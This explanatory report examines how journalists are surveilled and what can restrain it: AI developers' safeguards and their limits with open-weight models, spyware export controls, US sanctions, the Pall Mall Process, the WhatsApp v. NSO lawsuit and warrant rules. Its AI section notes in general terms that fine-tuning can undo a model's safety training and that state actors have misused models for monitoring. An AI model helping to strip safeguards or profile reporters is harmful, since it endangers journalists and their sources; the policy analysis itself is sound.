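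Suppose a user uploads 12 hours of Spanish audio and asks for a transcript, a list of every name, and a summary of what each person said about a road contract. The user might be an investigative reporter with a week of interviews or a police analyst with a week of wiretaps, and a developer couldn't tell which from the request alone. If developers blocked all such requests, reporters would lose one of the most useful things AI can do for them, while the police could still transcribe the audio by running Whisper on their own machines.

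Monitoring how customers use a model gives its developer slightly more evidence of surveillance. An agency tapping the phones of 40 people would upload about 120 hours of calls every day, and the same voices would recur. But a broadcaster transcribing its archive could upload just as much. To tell the two apart, someone at the company might have to read the transcripts, including those of any newsroom it had wrongly suspected.

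### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards don't work on an open-weight model running on the user's own computer. The developer can't check the user's identity, filter the answers, see the requests or close an account. The model may still refuse harmful requests, but a skilled user can undo much of its safety training by fine-tuning it.

Security agencies already seem to use such models. The Chinese user who planned the Takaichi campaign also claimed that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two language models from China, and with YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, but the claim is plausible given the Llama code that OpenAI had seen a year earlier and the platform in Mali.

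#### The head start of closed models

When a new ability appears first in a closed model, safeguards can limit its misuse until an open-weight model has the same ability.

If open-weight models were, for example, three months behind closed models in general ability and six months behind in hacking, a general ability that first appeared in a closed model in early December 2026 would reach open-weight models in March 2027, and a hacking ability that appeared at the same time would reach them in June. The gap for a particular task, such as breaking into an iPhone, could be shorter or longer.

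Such a delay hardly matters for most work with text. The version of Llama in the Chinese monitoring tool was a small model already available in early 2025, and today's open-weight models are far better at translating messages or sorting posts. Safeguards on the newest closed models cannot take those abilities away from an agency that already has them.

#### Removing dangerous material before training

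A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning something dangerous, for example by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. A hypothetical model might score 90% on a hacking test if trained with this material and 80% if trained without it, when its predecessor scored 30%.

Removing the data would raise the model's failure rate on the test from 10% to 20%, but it would take away only a sixth of the improvement over the older model. Real results could be better or worse. Hacking draws on general programming and reasoning skills that a developer will want to keep, so removing data is unlikely to eliminate the ability. Someone who has the removed data could also train the model on it or include it in a request.

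The method still has an advantage over account checks and bans, because the gap in the model's knowledge remains wherever the model is run. It may be worth using against hacking even if the effect is modest. It offers almost no protection against profiling, since a developer can't remove the ability to read Spanish, recognise names and summarise conversations without ruining the model for everyone.

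#### What open-weight models give reporters

Open-weight models can also protect the press. A newsroom can run one on a computer with no internet connection to transcribe an interview or search leaked documents, so the material never reaches an AI company that a government could order to hand it over. Restricting these models to stop police from using them would also take this option away from reporters.

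### Who these safeguards can stop

Safeguards are probably most effective against people with little money or technical skill. A local politician's aide who wants abusive messages or a fake login page will often give up, or settle for something cruder, if a commercial model refuses. This protection will last only while uncensored models are harder to use than ChatGPT, which may not be long.

AI developers can delay a surveillance vendor's product by monitoring how their models are used and banning accounts early. The delay may be short if the vendor can do the same programming with an open-weight model, and it ends once the product runs without the banned account. Developers would therefore do better to look for people building surveillance tools than to wait for evidence that someone has used one.

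Filters and identity checks are most valuable on the strongest closed models, where they could keep new hacking abilities from ordinary criminals until open-weight models catch up. Phone makers could use that time to find and fix some of the security flaws in their phones. The safeguards would hinder a spyware company with its own researchers less.

These measures do little to stop a national intelligence service with its own computers from profiling journalists or searching their calls, because it already has models that are good enough. An agency that buys access with a developer's approval is easier to restrain, because the developer can set conditions and withdraw the service, provided it finds out what the agency is doing.

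## Controls on selling and buying surveillance tools

An agency that AI developers refuse to serve can still buy a finished surveillance product. Governments can restrict that trade by requiring export licences, blacklisting sellers or limiting what their own agencies buy. Courts can make sellers pay damages and make buyers release their contracts. Governments designed most of these controls for spyware, so the controls often don't cover facial recognition or advertising data.

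### How an export licence works

A company that wants to sell a controlled product abroad must get a licence from its own government. The company tells officials what the product does, who will use it and for what purpose. The officials check whether the product is on a control list, then weigh the benefits of the sale against the risk of misuse. They can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions, such as limiting use to one named agency.

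Governments traditionally weighed the money from a sale against the danger to national or international security. Korzak (2025) explains in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* that spyware has added concerns about human rights and about the effect on people who defend computer networks, since these defenders use some of the same techniques as attackers.

Export licensing depends heavily on what the buyer says. A police force that wants to read a reporter's messages can truthfully tell the exporting country that it investigates kidnappings. Once it has the spyware, licensing officials usually can't see whose phones it hacks. NSO says it doesn't know what its customers are investigating, so the Israeli government can hardly find out by asking the company. A seller can also avoid strict rules by moving its offices to a country with looser ones.

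### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The main international control list covering surveillance tools comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export rules for conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In 2013, after the Arab Spring revealed how governments had used Western companies' spyware, the members added systems that monitor internet traffic across a network and products related to intrusion software, which is used to hack devices.

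Members agree on the list by consensus, but each country writes and applies its own rules. The EU acted fairly quickly. The United States proposed rules in 2015 that security researchers said would cover ordinary defensive work, such as testing a client's network or reporting a flaw to the company that could fix it. The United States dropped the proposal, negotiated exemptions, and put the controls into force only in 2021.

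The Wassenaar Arrangement still works, but slowly. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated the control lists that year. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, a Russian veto has blocked several additions to the lists, and a growing number of states have adopted the blocked controls on their own.

Israel, where NSO is based, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so a stricter Wassenaar list would not have obliged it to stop sales of Pegasus to Mexico.

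### Israel's licences

Israel has adopted similar controls in its own law, though Korzak says its rules on intrusion software are less strict than those Wassenaar members agreed in 2013. Israel's defence ministry must approve every export of Pegasus, so unless NSO broke the law, officials approved the sales to Panama and Mexico, and the licences did not prevent the abuse that followed.

Licensing officials may also have their own reasons to approve a sale. NSO's co-founder reportedly entered Panama on an Israeli diplomatic passport, and a government that helps a company sell its product is unlikely to scrutinize the buyer closely.

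The ministry's records could still help expose abuse. El Salvador denies being an NSO customer, and no contract has surfaced. The Israeli ministry presumably knows whether it approved a sale to El Salvador, and could settle the question by publishing a list of approved countries. Korzak argues that governments need to collect and make accessible data on licence applications, approvals and refusals, because otherwise nobody can assess how well the controls work.

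### The EU's rules

The European Union revised its regulation on dual-use exports in 2021 and gave human rights a larger role in licensing decisions. Authorities can require a licence for some surveillance products that are not on the EU's control list if a buyer might use them for repression. But each member state still issues its own licences, so some may be more lenient than others.

The regulation would not have stopped NSO from selling Pegasus directly from Israel to El Salvador. It matters more for companies that export from Europe, but enforcement there has been weak. In 2023 an inquiry by the European Parliament found that several governments had used Pegasus in violation of EU law. The Parliament recommended that states notify people they had spied on, and called for a fund to cover victims' legal costs and an independent laboratory to examine their phones. *Spied on by governments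 with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) quotes Saskia Bricmont, a member of the inquiry committee, as saying that "nothing has been done" three years later.

Greece has gone further than other EU countries by using its criminal courts. In February 2026 a court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian, over the use of the company's Predator spyware. They face up to eight years in prison, but the sentences are suspended while they appeal. The journalist Thanasis Koukakis, one of the victims, waited almost five years for the verdict, and nobody has publicly identified the people who ordered the surveillance.

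### US blacklisting and sanctions

The US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on its Entity List in November 2021. American companies generally need a licence to supply listed firms with goods or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) says the department listed the two firms for malicious cyber activities.

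The last known infections in El Salvador happened that same month, so the listing came too late for *El Faro*. It also did not stop NSO's customers in Mexico, where Pegasus infected phones at the human rights group Centro PRODH from June 2022, seven months after the listing. Candiru's customers were still using its spyware against Al Jazeera in 2024 and 2025.

The listing seems to hurt NSO, since the company appears keen to get off the list. Outside experts read its transparency report as part of a campaign to be removed and enter the US market. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* points out that, unlike earlier editions, the report omits how many customers NSO rejected, investigated, suspended or dropped over human rights abuses. Those figures would be the most useful for judging whether the company has changed.

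Treasury sanctions are tougher because they can freeze a person's US assets and bar Americans from doing business with them. In 2024 the Biden administration sanctioned several people and companies connected with Intellexa. US officials said the group kept selling spyware after the first round of sanctions that March. They also alleged that users of its Predator spyware had targeted more than 50 US government staff.

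The Treasury has since lifted the sanctions on three of these people: Merom Harpaz, whom officials described as a top executive; Andrea Gambazzi, whose company processed payments; and Sara Hamou, a specialist in offshore companies. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* quotes Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, who wants evidence that the three have cut their ties with the group. Lifting sanctions on someone who has left the business is reasonable and may encourage others to leave. Without a published reason, though, other spyware executives may conclude they only need to wait for a new administration.

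### American owners and the US spyware order

Several spyware companies founded in Israel now have American owners. A group of US investors bought NSO in 2025. Rijo writes that Israeli media reported a $30 million purchase of Candiru by the US firm Integrity Partners, and that Candiru now operates as Integrity Labs. Israeli media also reported that AE Industrial Partners, an American private equity firm, had bought Paragon. Citizen Lab found Paragon's Graphite spyware on journalists' iPhones.

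The change of ownership has not by itself ended NSO's blacklisting in the United States. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) still described the company as blacklisted in June 2026. But American owners may find it easier to lobby the US government, and they could make NSO look less like a foreign security threat.

That could matter under the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14093* (2023), which restricts the commercial spyware that US federal agencies may use. As quoted by Access Now, the order rules out tools that pose significant security risks to the United States or "significant risks of improper use by a foreign government or foreign person". The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Spy Games* that agencies may still buy commercial spyware they judge not to carry such risks. The order doesn't cover spyware the government makes itself,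 and it doesn't mention state or local police.

Paragon has been the main public test. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a contract with Paragon's American subsidiary in 2024, and the Biden administration paused it about a week after the news broke. The Trump administration revived it in August 2025. The contract was closed on 20 January 2026, according to a procurement notice cited in KETR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). But in April, ICE's acting director told lawmakers that he had approved a commercial spyware tool for use against drug traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations, and had certified that it complied with the order. The Department of Homeland Security won't say which tool.

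Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, argued that Paragon's sale to an American owner let ICE get around the order. The concern is fair, but the wording Access Now quotes also covers misuse by foreign customers, which an American-owned company can also have. The bigger weakness is that the agency seeking the spyware also certifies it as safe.

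The US order would not have stopped El Salvador or Mexico from buying Pegasus, because it applies only to US agencies. It could still affect such purchases indirectly, since a seller that hopes for American contracts has a reason to avoid scandals elsewhere. Paragon said in June 2025 that it had ended its contracts with Italian intelligence agencies after Italy declined its offer to help find out whether the agencies had used Graphite against a journalist. Sellers should act this way, but no evidence shows that the US order was the reason.

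### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on rules for commercial hacking tools. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought such tools.

The first result was *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025). Under the code, governments should license exports only to a specific user for a defined lawful purpose, and consider the risk of repression. They should record who authorises the use of spyware and let a court, legislature or other independent body review it. They should also look for ways to exclude irresponsible sellers from government contracts. The code is voluntary, and more than a dozen of its practices consist only of "exploring opportunities" to do something.

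Colombia reportedly bought Pegasus for $13 million in cash. A government following the Pall Mall Process's code would have defined which agency could buy the spyware and kept a record of its use, but the code has no penalty for a government that signs it and then pays in cash anyway. Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher quoted in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), thinks many governments are unlikely to accept an accountability mechanism, particularly those whose armies and intelligence services have few other options. Twenty-seven countries have signed the code, but Israel and India, which both have spyware companies, are not taking part.

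Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed them at a conference attended by 43 countries. Under the guidelines, companies should vet customers, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. They need only "consider" remedies for victims, and there are again no penalties.

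Rights groups had asked for more, including a mandatory kill switch that would let a seller shut down a customer's system, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). A kill switch helps only if the seller finds out about the abuse in time. The Salvadoran infections continued for sixteen months, and the public learned of them only after the last known one. NSO could have cut off the operator sooner only if it had been checking who was targeted, which it says it does not do.

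Some critics think the Pall Mall Process does harm by making spyware respectable. NSO has already tried to associate itself with the process. *Spyware Vendor's Pall Mall Claims Trigger Civil Society Backlash* (Apostol, 2026) reports that in February 2026 civil society groups accused the company of using the process to repair its reputation. Officials replied that NSO had not been invited and that responding to a public consultation did not amount to an endorsement.

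Uren (2026), in *Punish the Wicked, Reward the Righteous*, calls voluntary standards of this kind "relatively useless without strong government action". That seems right, but the governments behind the guidelines buy these tools and license their export, so they could make following the guidelines a condition of sales and export licences.

### What the licensing rules cover

Export rules fit spyware better than they fit the other technologies used to watch journalists.

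| Technology | Export controls | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mercenary spyware | Covered by Wassenaar members, the EU and Israel, though not in the same terms | Officials approve a customer without seeing its later targets |
| Live facial recognition | Not among the two items Wassenaar added in 2013 | The same software has many ordinary uses, and a city can buy it from a local supplier |
| Advertising data | Not among the two items Wassenaar added in 2013 | Data flow constantly through auctions and brokers, often without a single sale that officials could review |
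| AI models | The US has used export controls on a developer's models | Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded |

A rule that stopped only Pegasus would have left the Salvadoran police free to buy Webloc, which could show them where a reporter's phone spent each night. Clearview AI sold Argentina's security ministry access to its face search for $33,500. That purchase was small enough to attract little attention from licensing officials, even if licensing rules did cover it.

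Export controls, long used on hardware and spyware, have most recently been applied to AI models. The US government used them on Anthropic's models in June 2026. These controls work best on closed models, because the developer can cut off foreign users when the government orders it to. An order issued after the release of an open-weight model such as Llama would not stop people already running it.

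Officials would find it harder to decide whether to license a general-purpose model than Pegasus. Pegasus exists to break into phones, whereas a police force could use the same language model to translate a witness statement and to profile a reporter. Officials would have to regulate how the model is used rather than the model itself, and they have had little success doing that with spyware.

### WhatsApp against NSO

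A lawsuit has revealed more about NSO's business in Mexico than any licensing authority has. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over the attack on about 1,400 of its users. In December 2024 a federal judge in California, Phyllis Hamilton, found NSO liable. The following May a jury awarded WhatsApp more than $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages, according to SecurityWeek (2025).

The damages were a modest deterrent. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million. The final judgment was $4,447,190, about $3,200 for each person targeted, and the money goes to WhatsApp rather than to those people. Colombia alone reportedly paid NSO almost three times the total judgment for Pegasus.

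The injunction is a greater threat to NSO. In October 2025 Hamilton permanently barred the company from targeting WhatsApp and its users. In a filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business". The company had an incentive to exaggerate, but it fought hard to suspend the order. Hamilton refused in December, and MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025) quotes her as finding no "strong showing" that NSO was likely to win its appeal on liability.

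That appeal, which also covers the injunction and the damages, went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. In May 2026, the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other groups filed a brief that supported keeping the injunction (CPJ, 2026). The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) describes another brief, about the threat spyware poses to free expression and the press.

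#### The problem of proving a breach

In June 2026 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court, accusing it of breaking the injunction. Meta said it had disrupted new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into opening malicious links. Its evidence came from one of its security engineers, who had found 23 new accounts with technical features that Meta associated with NSO's testing.

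On 16 October, Hamilton denied WhatsApp's request to hold NSO in contempt. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that WhatsApp had withheld details of how it found the accounts because publishing them would help spyware companies avoid detection. The judge called this "a calculated risk" and said WhatsApp had not provided clear and convincing evidence, but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

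A court shouldn't punish a company based on evidence the company has no fair chance to challenge. But if plaintiffs have to reveal their detection methods, even a successful lawsuit could make later attacks harder to detect. Apple dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for this reason. Judges can sometimes examine sensitive evidence in private, though NSO's lawyers would still need to see enough of it to defend the company.

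#### What the case achieved for Mexico

WhatsApp sued NSO over attacks in 2019, including those on 456 people in Mexico, so the suit could not have prevented them. An earlier injunction would have blocked only attacks through WhatsApp, and in 2022 NSO's customers broke into phones through Apple's HomeKit and iMessage instead.

Meta's lawsuit against NSO did much to expose the abuse. It produced the list of victims by country and led NSO's lawyer to confirm in court that Mexico had been a customer. Getting this evidence took more than five years and a plaintiff with Meta's wealth.

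Journalists who sue for themselves face a harder task than WhatsApp, which had its own server records as evidence, because a reporter may have only an infected phone. Journalists from *El Faro* sued NSO in California. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, ruling that it didn't belong in a US court, but an appeals court revived it in 2025. If such a case reaches the stage where the two sides exchange evidence, it could show who operated the spyware, which the forensic work in El Salvador did not establish.

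### Vetting by advertising companies

Advertising companies can cut off a surveillance firm without a judge's permission, and much faster than a court can. When Google and IAB Europe dropped Discover-Tech in October 2026, several ad platforms also stopped working with it.

But Google and IAB Europe had approved the firm for almost six years, and a better check could probably have caught it earlier. An ad exchange that asked to see a few real advertising clients, and noticed the surveillance executive on the board, would have had good reason to refuse the firm. Refusal might well have kept the malicious ads away from Al Jazeera, though the owners could then have set up another company under a different name.

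Removing one buyer does much less to limit location tracking, because ad auctions still send the same data to all the other buyers. To protect reporters from tools such as Webloc, ad exchanges would need to send less data in each message, for example by leaving out precise locations and device identifiers. Advertisers would then be less able to target ads.

### Mexico's Pegasus contracts

Controls on buyers matter most where the seller's government does not want to intervene. In August 2026 a Mexican appeals court upheld an order requiring the defence ministry to release two contracts linked to Pegasus. Aristegui Noticias' *Tribunal Colegiado confirma amparo que ordena a Defensa entregar contratos de Pegasus* (2026) describes how long that took. The news site has a stake in the story because its founder, Carmen Aristegui, was a target and the site took part in the investigation that revealed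 the army's purchases.

R3D, the Mexican digital-rights group, had asked for the contracts under freedom of information law. The defence ministry first replied that they did not exist. Records from the federal auditor matched internal army documents that hackers had leaked, and together they showed deals worth more than 140 million pesos. In January 2023 the national transparency institute, INAI, ordered the ministry to release redacted versions of the contracts. A month later the ministry said it had found the contracts, but it classified their contents for five years on national security grounds.

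R3D went to court and won in June 2024, and the ministry appealed. The appeals court held that the ministry had gone far past the deadline for obeying a final and binding decision. The ruling depends on an order from INAI and does not establish a general right to see spyware contracts. INAI has since been abolished, so it can't help the next person who requests such a contract.

The contracts, from 2018 and 2019, were with Comercializadora Antsua, a company that held the rights to sell Pegasus in Mexico. A leaked document dates one deal to 12 April 2019, and the ministry told the auditor that it made payments in 2019 and 2020. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office in December 2018, so it is very hard to argue that his government only inherited a system bought by its predecessor.

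Publishing the army's April 2019 contracts when it signed them could have warned people more than a year before Pegasus infected Raymundo Ramos's phone in August 2020. But only readers who knew what to look for would have recognized the spyware, because the contracts call it a "Remote Information Monitoring Service" and name a Mexican reseller instead of NSO. Useful disclosure rules would therefore require agencies to state who makes the product and what it does.

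### Warrants, logs and notification

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has set out what a lawful surveillance system requires, above all in a case brought by members of CAJAR, a Colombian lawyers' collective. EFF's guide to these standards, by Alimonti, explains that any interference with privacy must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be suitable, necessary and proportionate. A government that cites national security must identify a specific threat to something like the country's territory or independence.

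The law must be public and must specify which methods agencies may use, against what kinds of people, on what level of suspicion and for how long. It must also set out how each operation is authorised and supervised. Intelligence agencies should not have the power to arrest people or conduct criminal investigations, because combining these powers with intelligence work increases the risk of abuse.

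Nicaragua's law fails these standards outright because it gives the state access to private communications without a court order. Costa Rica's decree is a less obvious problem because it is public, but it keeps secret which surveillance products the government buys. Alimonti lists budgets and technologies among the information that states too often conceal.

Alimonti also refers readers to a set of 13 principles on surveillance that include approval by a competent judicial authority, notification of the person under surveillance and public oversight. In Brazil's First Mile scandal, ABIN's reported 30,000 searches were made without court authorisation and averaged about 33 a day. If each search had needed a judge's approval, the agency would have had to apply for that many warrants or choose its targets more carefully.

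A warrant protects a journalist only if the agency tells the judge honestly who the target is and why it wants to monitor them. An agency could describe a reporter as a criminal's associate, as the Colombian army did in its files on people who had interviewed guerrillas. Judges need to know when a request concerns a journalist, because the surveillance also puts at risk sources the request doesn't name.

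Secure logs let somebody check later how officers used their access. Investigators could count ABIN's searches, so some record must have survived. The log should include the reason for each search and be kept where the system's users can't alter it. If an outside body had regularly reviewed the log, it could have exposed the misuse of First Mile within months. Brazilian police announced their investigation in January 2024, more than two and a half years after ABIN had stopped using the tool.

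Under a duty to notify, people would learn that the state had watched them, once telling them no longer endangered an investigation. Brazilian press associations had to ask the Supreme Court in February 2024 which journalists ABIN had monitored. If notification had been required, the affected reporters could have warned their sources and sued without first guessing that they had been monitored. An agency that spies illegally won't volunteer this information, so an independent body with access to the logs would have to send the notices.

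In Chile, people were sentenced in June 2026 for spying on the journalist Mauricio Weibel. Criminal sentences come too late to protect the sources in the case itself, but they give other officers a personal reason to refuse improper orders.

### Lawful use or a ban

The best argument for allowing spyware is that some serious criminals communicate only through encrypted apps. A Mexican prosecutor investigating the murder of a journalist such as Javier Valdez might have no other way to read the suspects' messages before the suspects flee. Police can seize a phone, but that would alert the gang and could get an informant killed. The French foreign ministry, which helps to lead the Pall Mall Process, says states have used these tools against organised crime. A ban on commercial spyware would in effect leave a small country that can't develop its own without any.

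Opponents of spyware answer that it takes far more than any single investigation needs. Krzysztof Brejza was running an opposition election campaign when Poland's anti-corruption bureau had his phone infected with Pegasus. He told Rijtano that the operators obtained 85,000 messages covering ten years, and that national television broadcast altered versions of some of them to discredit him. Ten years of messages from a reporter's phone could identify nearly all of the reporter's sources. A judge who approved a search for evidence of one crime would have little control over what an agency did with the rest of the data.

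Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, objects that the Pall Mall Process moves governments from denying they use spyware to embracing it. This risk is greatest where the agencies that spy on journalists also control the safeguards.

A ban would also be easier to enforce in one respect. A victim now has to show that spyware infected their phone and that the government had no lawful reason to use it, and the government can withhold its reasons by citing national security. Under a ban, the infection alone would prove a violation. But investigators would still have to find the infection and identify the customer, and companies could move to countries that had not joined the ban. About 100 governments already own such tools, and a ban that bound only the governments willing to join would not cover many of the worst users.

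Without waiting for a worldwide ban, exporting countries could refuse to license sales to any agency that can't show that it obtains warrants, keeps secure logs and answers to an independent reviewer. They could also cancel support when an agency stops meeting those conditions. Mexico's defence ministry would have had trouble meeting them, since it told the country's own transparency system that its contracts did not exist.
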